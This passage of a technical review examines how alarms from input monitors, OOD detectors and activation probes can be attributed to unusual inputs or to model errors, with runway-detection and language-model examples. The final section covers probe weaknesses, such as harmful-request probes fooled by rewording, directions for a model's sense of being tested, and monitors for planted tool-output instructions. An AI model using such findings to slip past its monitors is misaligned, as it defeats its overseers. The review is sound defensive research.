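Dario and colleagues didn't label the alarms by cause, so they didn't measure how often the three positions lead to the right diagnosis, but their figures allow two rough estimates.

Averaged over the fifteen altered sets, the image check rejected 76% of pictures, compared with 19% of the originals, so its alarm makes the odds that a picture has been altered about four times higher. The box monitor rejected 18% of altered pictures and 11% of originals, so its alarm makes those odds only 1.7 times higher. This supports using a separate input check to recognize unusual pictures, at least for alterations like these. Results varied widely across the sets, however, and for medium frosted blur the image check's alarm was no evidence that a picture had been altered.

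The second estimate concerns diagnosis by elimination. On the original test set, the first two checks rejected 34.9% of pictures, and the box monitor rejected another 5.9% that both had passed, for a total of 40.8%. The detector was wrong on about 39% of these additional pictures, so an engineer who concluded that it had misread each one would have been mistaken about three times in five. Some of the detector's errors on them may also have involved unusual pictures that the earlier checks had missed.

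### Using the features of a separate model

A monitor that measures only brightness or edges can't detect a cross painted on a runway or a dog on a road. It needs richer features to recognize unfamiliar content, and these can come from a network other than the one it monitors. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tests this with vision foundation models, which are large networks trained on varied images for general use.

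One monitor for a driving system was built by passing the system's training pictures through a foundation model and fitting a density model to the resulting features. The density model assigns high values to features that are common in the training set and low values to rare ones. A new picture goes through the same foundation model, and a low density raises an alarm. The calculation doesn't use the driving system's own network.

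Keser and colleagues compared five ways of scoring the features. The simplest measures how closely a new picture's features point in the same direction as the average training features. The most flexible is a normalizing flow, a reversible network $g$ trained to turn the training features into a standard Gaussian. The density at features $f$ is then

$$p(f) = \mathcal{N}(g(f);\,0, I)\;\left|\det \frac{\partial g}{\partial f}\right|.$$

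The first factor is the Gaussian density at $g(f)$. The second corrects for the stretching done by $g$. If $g$ triples volumes around $f$, the training features were three times as concentrated around $f$ as the Gaussian is around $g(f)$.

The training pictures came from Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes and similar views. The test sets added obstacles, fog or rain. The table gives AUROCs for telling these pictures from ordinary Cityscapes pictures. The first two rows are monitors that read DeepLabV3+, a network that labels every pixel of the scene, and the last two read a separate network of the type called Swin:

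| Monitor | Real obstacles | Inserted objects | Synthetic fog | Synthetic rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score of the monitored network | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| GradNorm (uses its gradients) | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Swin trained on ImageNet, with a flow | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Grounding DINO, with a flow | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Grounding DINO, a foundation model trained to find objects that match a text description, did best on all four sets. But even a separate network with ordinary ImageNet training did much better on obstacles than the monitors that read DeepLabV3+. GradNorm's results on fog and rain show that a monitor can also recognize unusual pictures well by reading the monitored network, although its alarm is harder to attribute to either the input or the model.

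The monitor may have scored well by detecting differences in the streets or traces of editing rather than the obstacles themselves. The real obstacles come from a different dataset, with other streets, and a program painted the inserted objects into existing pictures. This may not matter for rejecting pictures, but an engineer deciding what new training data to collect would need to know what the monitor detected.

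Keser and colleagues also tested whether unusual pictures led to errors. They took three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and ran them on street scenes from India, keeping only the pictures that the monitor rated most familiar. The measure is the mean overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes:

| Pictures kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
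| All | 43.6% | 45.9% | 34.2% |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7% | 46.8% | 35.4% |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.9% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4% | 50.5% | 38.4% |

The monitor had no access to the three networks, yet its score was weakly related to the quality of each network's predictions. Rejecting three quarters of the pictures raised the overlap by only four to six percentage points, and the networks still did poorly on the pictures that were kept. The experiment doesn't show whether a monitor that reads the segmentation network would have chosen better pictures to keep.

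### Whether the second network can misread the picture

A foundation model is also a neural network, so it can give an ordinary picture unusual features or a strange picture ordinary ones. The monitor computes its score from these features, $g_\phi(x)$, so the score depends on both the picture $x$ and the foundation model's weights $\phi$. An alarm therefore does not show whether the picture or the foundation model is at fault, and the same problem arises with alarms from the detector's own features.

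The results of Keser and colleagues show that this is a practical problem. The next table gives each monitor's FPR95, here the share of unusual pictures it accepted. All of them used a normalizing flow:

| Foundation model | Real obstacles | Dense synthetic fog | Real rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | 16% | 0% | 35% |
| CLIP (ResNet-50x64) | 37% | 21% | 22% |
| DINO (ViT-B/8) | 59% | 9% | 58% |
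| DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) | 46% | 54% | 58% |

Every row uses the same pictures, so the differences must come from the foundation models and the flows fitted to them. DINOv2's monitor accepted more than half of the foggy pictures, while Grounding DINO's accepted none, but Grounding DINO was no longer ahead in real rain. The choice of density model also mattered. With Grounding DINO's features, the AUROC for inserted objects was 0.99 with a flow but only 0.61 with the simplest comparison to the average.

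False alarms remain common even with the best combination. If 2% of pictures contain an unexpected obstacle, and a monitor catches 84% of those but also rejects 5% of ordinary pictures, only about a quarter of its alarms will be correct. The rest will come from ordinary pictures whose features are rare in the second network.

A second network therefore doesn't prove that a picture is unusual, as the objection says, but it still helps with attribution because it rules out a fault in the detector as the cause of an alarm. The score $s(g_\phi(x))$ doesn't depend on the detector's weights $\theta$, so retraining, damaging or replacing the detector leaves every alarm unchanged. An alarm from a feature monitor could still be caused by a fault in the detector.

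This benefit shrinks if the two networks have a common origin. The runway model in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* is built on DINOv2-S, one of the models that Keser and colleagues tested as a monitor. Suppose a team monitored that runway model with the original DINOv2-S. Later changes to the runway model would not affect the alarms, but the monitor would not be an independent check. If both networks had inherited a tendency to confuse taxiways with runways, the monitor could overlook the features that misled the runway model, or react to the same ordinary pictures.

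An engineer can look for mistakes peculiar to one network by running the picture through several networks trained on different data. If they agree, a quirk of any single network is a less likely explanation. The networks may still share a weakness, as two detectors may, and each additional network takes computing time during the flight.

### Why rare does not mean out-of-distribution

It seems natural to avoid the choice of features by modelling the distribution of the pictures themselves. A generative model trained on ordinary pictures could estimate the density $p(x \mid \text{ID})$ of each new one, and the monitor could reject pictures with a low density. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that even a perfect density would not settle the matter, because the odds that a picture is OOD are

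$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})} \times \frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{ID})}.$$

The generative model supplies only the denominator of the first fraction. The numerator depends on how unusual pictures are distributed, which the training data can't show.

Suppose the contrast of ordinary runway pictures varies widely around an average of 50, while a faulty camera always produces a contrast of almost exactly 50. Measured by contrast alone, the faulty camera's pictures have the highest possible density under the model of ordinary pictures, so the monitor would rate them as more normal than most pictures from real approaches. The fault could be detected from a long run of nearly identical values, but not from any single picture.

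Density also depends on the scale of measurement. If brightness $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its density is 1 everywhere. If an engineer records $y = x^2$ instead, the density becomes $1/(2\sqrt{y})$. A picture with brightness 0.1 now has a density of 5, and one with brightness 0.9 has a density of 0.56. By this measure, the bright picture is now nine times rarer than the dark one, although neither has changed. In the ratio above, a change of scale multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the odds stay the same.

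The study also shows that a better model of ordinary data can make a worse detector. In its simplest example, ordinary data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD data a Gaussian with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The monitor uses a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ as its density model. The correct value, $\mu = 0$, gives an AUROC of about 0.86. As $\mu$ moves towards minus infinity, the model fits the ordinary data less and less well, but the AUROC rises to 0.92.

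That example depends on knowing which side the OOD data are on. If their mean were −2, the same badly wrong model would have an AUROC of 0.08, while the correct one would still reach 0.86. The example still shows that a good fit to ordinary data doesn't guarantee good detection, but it isn't a reason to choose a poor density model when an engineer can't foresee what will be unusual.

The experiments support this. The researchers fitted one Gaussian per class to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, then deliberately worsened the fit by moving the covariance towards the identity matrix. OOD detection improved at every step. They also trained normalizing flows of several sizes on photographs of faces and tested them on CIFAR-10. The flows that modelled faces better were not consistently better at detecting the CIFAR-10 pictures. A diffusion transformer, a more modern type of image generator,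 failed badly at OOD detection when the researchers used its training loss as the score.

Keser and colleagues also used flows and got high scores, but they applied them to a foundation model's features instead of pixels, so these results don't contradict theirs. The results still make it hard to choose a monitor in advance. Keser and colleagues set the number of components in one of their density models with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a good fit to ordinary data and penalizes complexity. The criterion doesn't measure how well the density model will detect something new. Only a test on unusual pictures does that, and the team can test only the kinds of pictures it has.

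*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* suggests that typicality, or whether a picture lies where most ordinary pictures occur, is closer to what engineers want than density is. The two can differ greatly in spaces with many dimensions, because the point of highest density may have almost no data near it. But typicality has several definitions, and the choice between them can be arbitrary, even though the same picture can be typical under one and not under another.

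### Estimating errors from the conditions

An image check that rejects all foggy images doesn't account for how well the detector performs in fog. An uncertainty wrapper corrects this by combining measurements of the input with a record of the model's past errors. The design builds on *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018), which divides uncertainty into three types. Model fit covers the errors a model makes even in good conditions, data quality covers the additional errors caused by poor input, and scope compliance covers the errors that arise when someone uses the model outside the conditions for which it was trained and validated. "Scope" here means the intended application, not the set of inputs on which the model is correct.

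*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes how the wrapper estimates each part. Tests on labelled data measure model fit. A scope model collects facts such as the system's location, and a second component turns them into a probability that the system is outside its intended application. A quality model measures factors such as blur, and a "quality impact model" turns those into an expected error rate. The wrapper then combines the estimates for scope and quality.

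The wrapper can combine the two estimates by counting every prediction outside the intended conditions as wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 10% chance that the aircraft is outside those conditions, and that the detector is wrong on 20% of pictures of this quality inside them. The combined estimate is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%.

The quality impact model is usually a decision tree, which sorts test pictures into groups by their measured properties. Each group's error rate is used as the estimated error rate for new pictures in that group. One weakness is that a tiny change in blur can move a picture into another group and change its estimate abruptly.

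Given reliable measurements of fog and noise in the altered runway pictures, such a tree would estimate an error rate of about 29% for the strongest fog and 82% for the strongest noise. A team could then reject the noisy pictures and decide separately whether to accept the foggy ones, whereas the image check by Dario and colleagues rejected nearly all of both.

These rates also give a minimum for the share of errors that the alterations caused. The detector misread 20.2% of the original pictures, and the altered sets contain the same scenes. Under the strongest noise it misread 81.6%, so the noise must have caused errors on at least 61.4% of the pictures, or at least 75% of all the errors. For the strongest fog, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 31%, so most of the errors in fog might have happened without it.

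The calculation works for groups of pictures and needs a clean version of each scene. In flight, the wrapper gives the same estimate for all pictures with the same measured properties, so it can't identify which foggy picture the detector has misread. If the detector mistakes a taxiway for the runway on a clear day, the wrapper reports the low error rate that is normal for clear days.

Engineers also have to choose which properties to measure, and they can easily leave out the scope model. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) applied the method to blood sample analysis. It compared several sets of quality factors but did not implement a scope model, because every sample came from the intended application. It suggests that a future one could use the patient's age and sex, the usual range of the measured intensities, or an OOD score.

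## Separating signals inside the model's representation

A feature monitor usually combines all the features into one score, so its alarm doesn't show which features were unusual. An engineer could instead break the features into parts with known meanings, such as "runway edge" or "haze", and record which ones were present to give a reason for each alarm.

### Breaking runway features into atoms

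In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin and colleagues tried to separate the signals inside a network's representation, partly to meet European guidance on such representations. Their network locates the four corners of a runway, which a landing system can use to work out where the camera is.

The network, a fine-tuned DINOv2-S, divides a picture into 256 patches and computes an embedding $z_p$ for each patch $p$, which is a list of 384 numbers. A small prediction head then compares every embedding with a weight vector $w_k$ for corner $k$ and averages the patch centres $c_p$:

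$$(\hat u_k, \hat v_k) = \sum_p \alpha_{pk}\, c_p, \qquad \alpha_{pk} = \frac{e^{w_k^\top z_p}}{\sum_q e^{w_k^\top z_q}}.$$

The head has only about 1,500 parameters, so nearly all the processing needed to find the runway has to happen in the embeddings. The median error on test pictures was 1.9 pixels.

To split the embeddings into parts, the researchers used sparse dictionary learning. It looks for a set of directions $d_1, \dots, d_{512}$, called atoms, such that a few of them add up to any given embedding:

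$$z_p \approx x_1 d_1 + x_2 d_2 + \dots + x_{512}\, d_{512}, \quad \text{with at most eight nonzero } x_j.$$

The K-SVD algorithm alternates between choosing the best few atoms for each embedding and adjusting the atoms to improve the fit. With eight atoms per embedding, it reproduced more than 90% of the variance.

The limit of eight matters because there are more atoms than dimensions, so the same embedding has many decompositions. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the dictionary contained atoms for edges (1, 0), haze (0, 1) and threshold markings (0.6, 0.8). The embedding (3, 4) is three units of edge plus four of haze, but it is also five units of threshold marking. A sparse method picks the second decomposition because it needs only one atom. That choice is right only if the network combines few features at a time, which the method assumes.

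### Content and style

An atom is more useful to an engineer who knows what it means. Valentin and colleagues sorted the atoms into two groups by how often each was active in pictures from four sources: a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two collections of satellite images. All four show runways from the approach, but each has its own colours and textures. An atom that is active equally often in all four probably responds to the runway or its surroundings, and the researchers call it contentful. They call an atom stylistic if it is active mainly in one or two sources.

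If $p_j^s$ is the share of patches from source $s$ in which atom $j$ is active, the measure of unevenness is

$$CV_j = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } p_j^s \text{ over the sources}}{\text{mean of } p_j^s \text{ over the sources}}.$$

An atom with rates of 10%, 9%, 11% and 10% has a value of about 0.07. One with rates of 37%, 1%, 1% and 1% has the same mean but a value of about 1.6. Atoms with values below the median count as content and the rest as style.

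In a small, lightly curated selection, the content atoms responded to threshold markings, runway edges and the horizon, and the style atoms to textures and rendering artefacts, which fits their names. But splitting at the median labels half the atoms as content regardless of what they respond to. The researchers also point out that if all four sources share an accidental property, such as clear skies, an atom for that property will be classed as content.

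They then multiplied each atom's effect on the prediction head by its average activity to estimate how much the head relies on that atom. Content atoms accounted for 82% of the total. A second network, trained from scratch instead of from DINOv2's weights, had a median error of 3.2 pixels, yet its content atoms accounted for 80%. The difference in share is well within the variation between training runs, so it doesn't explain why one network is more accurate.

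The 82% may also be weak evidence that the head relies more on content atoms. Suppose every atom affects the head equally when active, each content atom is equally active in all four sources, and each style atom is active at that same rate in only one. If the sources are the same size, any picture can contain all 256 content atoms but only 64 of the style atoms. Content atoms then receive 80% of the total even though the head treats both kinds alike. Real style atoms are probably less confined to one source, which would bring this baseline closer to 50%. A firmer test would remove atoms and measure how far the predicted corners move, which the researchers leave for future work.

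### A monitor for missing content

The monitor reads a summary of the picture, in which each patch counts as much as it does in the head's own prediction. It breaks the summary into at most eight atoms and notes only whether each atom is active ($a_j = 1$) or not ($a_j = 0$). The probability that the picture is acceptable is

$$\hat p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j \beta_j a_j\Big), \qquad b \le 0,\; \beta_j \ge 0,$$

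where $\sigma$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-t})$, which turns any number into a probability. The constraints make rejection the default, and an active atom can only count in a picture's favour. During training, a penalty on the size of the weights pushes most of them to zero, which leaves a short list of atoms.

A hypothetical monitor might have $b = -3$ and weights of 2.5 for threshold markings and 1.5 for runway edges. If both atoms are active, the probability is 0.73. If only the runway-edge atom is active, it is 0.18, so the monitor rejects the picture, and the log shows that the threshold markings were missing, a detail that a Mahalanobis distance wouldn't supply.

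At one setting of the penalty, the real monitor kept 34 of the 512 atoms and reached an AUROC of 0.96. Of those 34, 78% were contentful, compared with about 50% for a random choice. So the monitor selected atoms common to all four sources more often than chance.

This design can miss unfamiliar things in a picture because no atom can count against the picture. A truck on the runway or a cross painted on it raises no alarm as long as enough of the expected atoms are active.

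### An absent runway or an undetected one

The AUROC of 0.96 measures how well the monitor separated acceptable pictures from those it had to reject. The acceptable pictures were the ordinary test crops, which contain the runway. Valentin and colleagues made the others by cutting a different window from the same images, with all four runway corners outside it, so nobody could locate the corners in them. They write that the monitor detects whether "the input contains a runway or not".

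That is a property of the input. A separate classifier that never read the runway network could probably learn the same distinction from the same labelled examples. For attribution, the difficult cases lie elsewhere:

| | Enough content atoms active | Too few active |
|---|---|---|
| Runway corners in the picture | Accept | Reject: the network failed to detect them |
| Corners outside the picture | Accept: something else resembles a runway | Reject: there is nothing to detect |

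Both cells on the right produce the same alarm with the same list of missing atoms. The experiment can't show that the monitor distinguishes them, because it labelled every picture in the top row acceptable. If the network failed to detect a visible runway and the monitor rejected the picture, the experiment counted the rejection as a false alarm.

Yet that picture is "out-of-model-scope" in the researchers' sense because features are missing, rather than because the prediction is wrong. By their definition, a taxiway picture that activates all the right atoms is in scope, even though the network puts the corners in the wrong place.

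The network read some of the test crops badly. The mean error across all the test crops was 4.4 pixels, more than twice the median, because a minority of errors were large. These occurred on runways that were partly hidden or partly out of frame. Comparing the alarms with these errors would show whether missing atoms predict a misreading. To tell the two cells on the right apart in flight, a system could use the aircraft's position and attitude to work out whether the runway should be in view. If it should be and the content atoms are inactive, either the network has missed the runway or something is hiding it.

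### Concepts that explain an alarm

Other researchers start from an existing out-of-distribution (OOD) detector and look for the parts that drive its decisions. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, did this for a classifier of 50 kinds of animal. They searched its features for directions that correspond to visual concepts, then rebuilt the features from the concept scores alone and ran the detector on the result. If the concepts capture what the detector uses, its AUROC should survive:

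$$\text{detection completeness} = \frac{\text{AUROC with rebuilt features} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC with original features} - 0.5}.$$

Concepts chosen only to explain the classifier preserved 98% of its accuracy above chance, but their detection completeness was only 0.77 for a softmax detector and 0.67 for an energy detector. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.90, a completeness of 0.77 means its AUROC drops to about 0.81. When Choi and colleagues also trained the concepts to reproduce the detector's scores, completeness rose to 0.96 and 0.94. Concepts that explain nearly all of a classifier's accuracy can therefore leave out much of what sets off the alarm.

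An example from Choi and colleagues shows how an engineer might use the concepts. The classifier labelled a picture from a collection of places as a collie, and the detector accepted it. The explanation was that the picture scored as high for "furry dog skin" as ordinary collies do, and it did show such fur. Choi and colleagues call errors of this kind understandable. However, a person made the diagnosis by comparing the concept with the picture.

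Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues automated this comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). They first built a detector from sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a dictionary much as K-SVD does. For each chosen layer of an ImageNet classifier, an autoencoder turns the activations into 1,024 or 2,048 numbers, most of them zero. The detector measures how closely the direction of this pattern matches that of the predicted class's average pattern, then averages the similarity over the layers.

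On a vision transformer, the detector's average AUROC over eight sets of unfamiliar content was 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven older scores. Most of the improvement came from pictures that look nothing like ImageNet, such as handwritten digits and textures. On the two hardest sets, the detector matched the best older score. With a ResNet-50, its average lead was only 0.003.

This score merges its parts into one number, but the more relevant experiment used them separately. GPT-5.5, a language model that can also read images, named each concept from the training photographs that activated it most. For each new picture, it then judged whether the three strongest concepts in each layer fitted what the picture showed. Concepts fitted ordinary photographs more often than OOD pictures, and the gap was wider in later layers.

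A concept that doesn't fit the picture is evidence that the classifier misread it, and finding that mismatch requires both the features and the picture. But the picture may still be unusual, because a classifier with no concept for an unfamiliar object can only activate concepts that fit badly. The experiment compared ordinary photographs with OOD ones, not with ordinary photographs that the classifier had misread. GPT-5.5 can also misname a concept or misjudge a picture, which adds a third possible source of error.

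The layer in which a mismatch appears might still help to identify the cause, but the evidence is mixed. Karmacharya and colleagues suggest that the layer could show whether a shift is low-level corruption or unfamiliar content. In their own results, corrupted photographs were easiest to detect in early layers, but so were textures, which are unfamiliar content. Unfamiliar objects were easiest to detect in the last layer, as were artistic renderings of familiar classes. The researchers advise reading the pattern "diagnostically rather than causally", because a mismatch in a late layer may have begun in an earlier one.

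### Whether a part keeps its meaning

All these methods assume that each part of the representation means the same thing in every image. Concept bottleneck models, which must predict through a layer of named concepts, make it possible to test this assumption. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) tested such models on clean and corrupted versions of the same images, using ten types of corruption at five strengths, and measured how much each concept's score changed. Some scores changed much more than others, although the scene was the same. A low score for "threshold markings" could therefore mean either that the markings are absent or that noise has distorted the score.

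Knowing which concepts are stable would help. In the study, choosing concepts with small shifts worked better than choosing the same number at random, for three models and two datasets. A runway team could base its check for missing content on atoms that barely change under fog or noise. Their absence would then be stronger evidence that the runway is out of view.

A concept can also respond to more than its name suggests. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains that when engineers train the concepts and the final prediction together, concept scores can carry information about the label that is unrelated to the concept. High accuracy on the task therefore does not prove that the model detects the concepts correctly.

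Some of this uncertainty comes from the dictionary, a second model that only approximates the first. Engineers might be able to do without it. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most individual neurons are understandable as they are, and reports that this is true of at least 99% of last-layer neurons in an image network with an improved architecture. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) cite a companion finding from Anthropic that neurons in language models rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. But when Shone and Dunlap used single neurons to detect harmful text, the neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

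If these findings hold for runway networks, a monitor could check for threshold markings by reading a neuron's activation directly. An engineer would know what the neuron normally responds to, but not whether an inactive neuron means that the marking is absent or that the network missed it.

### Two scores that react to different things

A team can also separate the signals without naming any parts, by computing one score that reacts to unusual inputs and another that reacts to errors. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, provide the figures to judge how well this might work. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on 200 ImageNet classes and tested each score on misread ordinary photographs and on nine OOD sets. With thresholds that accept 95% of correctly classified photographs, their results imply these rejection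 rates:

| Score | Misread ordinary photographs | Unfamiliar but similar objects | Tissue samples | Average of nine OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 48% | 40% | 70% | 57% |
| Size of the feature vector | 5% | 5% | 85% | 41% |

The softmax score rejects misread photographs and OOD pictures at similar rates, so its alarm hardly helps show whether the input or the model is at fault. A score based on the size of the feature vector (the sum of its absolute values) rejects misread photographs no more often than correctly classified ones, but rejects OOD pictures about eight times as often. An alarm from this score is evidence of an unusual input, even though the score comes entirely from the network's own features. A DenseNet showed the same pattern, rejecting about 1% of misread photographs and 20% of OOD pictures.

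The ratio is 16 for tissue samples but 1 for unfamiliar objects that resemble the training classes, so an alarm provides no evidence about those objects. Ordinary pictures also outnumber OOD ones in most applications, and these classifiers misread 19% of ordinary pictures. If 2% of 10,000 pictures are OOD, the feature score will reject about 83 of the 200 OOD pictures, 99 ordinary pictures that the classifier misread and 397 that it got right. Only one alarm in seven would then come from an OOD picture.

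Xia and Bouganis didn't use the two scores for diagnosis. They argue that there is "no need to separate" errors from OOD inputs if the system should reject both, and their method, SIRC, combines the scores into one. If $S_1$ is the softmax score, with a maximum of 1, and $S_2$ is a feature score with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on ordinary data, the result is

$$C = -(1 - S_1)\left(1 + e^{-(S_2 - \mu + 3\sigma)/\sigma}\right).$$

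When $S_2$ is near its usual value, the second factor is close to 1 and the combined score depends mostly on softmax. When $S_2$ is very low, the factor grows and lowers the combined score. Using a feature score called the residual, which measures how far the features stray from their usual directions, SIRC raised the average AUROC for OOD detection from 0.910 to 0.926. Its AUROC for detecting misclassified photographs fell by less than 0.002.

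The combined score $C$ is good for rejecting inputs but discards the evidence about the cause of the alarm. A picture with a softmax probability of 0.2 and an average feature score gets $C = -0.84$. This looks like an uncertain classification of an ordinary picture. A picture with a probability of 0.9 and a feature score five standard deviations below average gets the same $C$, although this looks like a confident classification of an unusual picture.

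*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) gives such combinations a stronger theoretical basis. Li and colleagues point out that this approach still produces a single confidence score. They use two thresholds instead, so each rejection could be labelled "unusual" if the image fails the OOD check, or "doubtful" if it passes that check but has a low softmax probability.

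These labels depend on the order of the tests. An image that fails both is labeled unusual, even if it is an ordinary image that the network processed badly enough to disturb both scores.

An image's label also depends on the thresholds. Li and colleagues tuned them for a CIFAR-100 classifier using CIFAR-10 photographs as the OOD images, which gave a softmax threshold of 0.927. When the OOD images in the test were handwritten digits, the best softmax threshold was 0.371. An image that passes the first check with a softmax probability of 0.6 is therefore "doubtful" under the first threshold but acceptable under the second. With the best thresholds, which the team could find only after seeing the digits, the F1 score would have been 0.319 instead of 0.260.

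## Alarms from the activations of language models

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and every layer computes hidden features for each token. Researchers usually call these features activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. A simple one averages the activations over the prompt to get a single vector $h$, then computes

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b),$$

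where $w$ and $b$ come from training on labelled examples and $\sigma$ again turns the result into a probability. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe can reuse them without running the model again, as *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) explains.

A probe is trained to detect a particular property, such as harmful intent, while a feature distance can react to anything unfamiliar. But the labelled examples used to train a probe usually fit several properties equally well, so its alarm is harder to interpret than it seems.

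### One pair of prompts, three explanations

Suppose a team trains a probe to catch harmful requests, using many pairs like the first two prompts in this invented table:

| Prompt | Contains "hack" | Model reads it as harmful | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I hack my neighbour's Wi-Fi? | yes | yes | yes |
| How do I fix my neighbour's Wi-Fi? | no | no | no |
| How can I tell if someone hacked my Wi-Fi? | yes | no | no |
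| How do I use my neighbour's Wi-Fi without them noticing? | no | yes | no |

In the training pair, the word "hack", the model's interpretation of the request and its refusal all occur together, so a probe that tracks any one of them scores perfectly. The last two prompts separate them. A probe for the word raises an alarm only on the question about being hacked, and a probe for the model's interpretation raises one only on the question about going unnoticed. A probe for refusal raises no alarm on either question.

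An alarm on the question about being hacked could also mean that the model has misread a harmless question as harmful. In that case, the probe would be working as intended and the model would be at fault.

### Changing the wording

One way to find out what a probe tracks is to keep the model fixed and reword the prompts. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on several open models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. On new prompts from the same datasets, accuracy was above 98%. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Finally, they had it rephrase these harmless versions. The table gives the probes' accuracy on one dataset:

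| Model | Original requests | Harmless, same phrasing | Harmless, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes flagged about three quarters of the harmless requests that kept the phrasing of harmful ones. They also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

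This test can show that a probe responds to wording, but not whether only the probe reacted to the phrasing or the model also misinterpreted the bread request as harmful. Checking whether the model refuses the request would help distinguish these cases. A probe that passes the test may still track either the model's interpretation of the request or its upcoming refusal, because a good paraphrase usually changes neither.

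The wording of the training prompts also affects the results. Some researchers look for a direction in the activations that shows whether a model represents a prompt as a test. They subtract the average activations on ordinary prompts from those on prompts that announce an evaluation, then score each model by how well this direction separates new examples. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six announcements and six ordinary framings, and put the same tasks inside all 36 combinations. Across four sizes of one model, the correlation between score and size ranged from −0.82 to +0.94 in three combinations that differed only in the ordinary framing. The choice of model accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. These four models are closely related and may differ little, but a team that used only one framing could have reported that scores rise strongly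 with size, or that they fall strongly.

### Comparing with a monitor that reads only the text

If a monitor that uses only the text does as well as a probe, the probe's success is not evidence that activations add anything. Wang and colleagues found that a classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 84–100% accuracy on the original datasets, usually above 95%.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, made this comparison part of a wider audit. The audit requires researchers to fix eight things before they interpret an alarm:

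- the target, such as a property of the input or a future action
- the information that a monitor without activations could see at the same moment
- which examples count as the same case, so that none appears in both training and test data
- when the monitor reads its score
- the unit that an alarm interrupts, such as a request or a whole task
- the competing monitor
- the data and rule that set the threshold
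- the costs

Gao applied the audit to four benchmarks, with one monitor that used text and other visible information, one that used activations and one that used both. For high-stakes requests, the text monitor relied on the words alone. In the other three settings, it also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model. Gao set each threshold on separate safe cases so that, with 95% confidence, no more than 5% of similar new cases would cause a false alarm. The last two columns give the share of target cases caught at that threshold:

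| What the monitor predicts | AUROC, text | AUROC, activations | AUROC, both | Caught, text | Caught, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request is high-stakes | 0.940 | 0.945 | 0.957 | 38% | 64% |
| The model will refuse | 0.899 | 0.934 | 0.935 | 61% | 72% |
| The agent will obey an instruction planted in a tool's output | 0.786 | 0.803 | 0.799 | 5% | 3% |
| A web agent's task will fail | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.871 | – | – |

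Adding activations clearly helped with high-stakes requests and refusals. For planted instructions, the text monitor caught two of 38 cases and the combined monitor caught one. The improvement was largest where the text monitor was simplest, but the settings also differed in many other ways, so this may not be the reason.

A high AUROC also didn't guarantee useful alarms. Another activation monitor for planted instructions had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts but caught none of the 38 cases at the 5% threshold. The web agent's monitors had no usable threshold because Gao had only 23 independent safe cases for setting one. Certifying a 5% limit with 95% confidence takes at least 59 such cases, the smallest $n$ for which $0.95^n$ is below 0.05.

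Gao set the threshold for detecting planted instructions to allow false alarms on 10% of safe cases. In testing, the text and combined monitors each raised false alarms on 15 of 75 safe cases, or 20%, and the activation monitor raised 14. If the test cases had been like those used to set the threshold, the activation monitor would have raised that many false alarms less than 0.2% of the time. The language model and the monitors had not changed, so the likely cause is a difference between the two sets of cases.

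### Why a gain from activations proves less than it seems

Let $O$ be all the text that the model has read and $A = f_\theta(O)$ its activations. With fixed weights $\theta$, the text determines the activations. Given $O$, they therefore add no information about a later outcome $Y$:

$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0.$$

An engineer could in principle rewrite any alarm rule based on $A$ as a rule based on $O$. When activations improve a monitor, the text monitor has failed to extract something from the text. Gao concludes that the gain does not prove that the activations contain privileged information.

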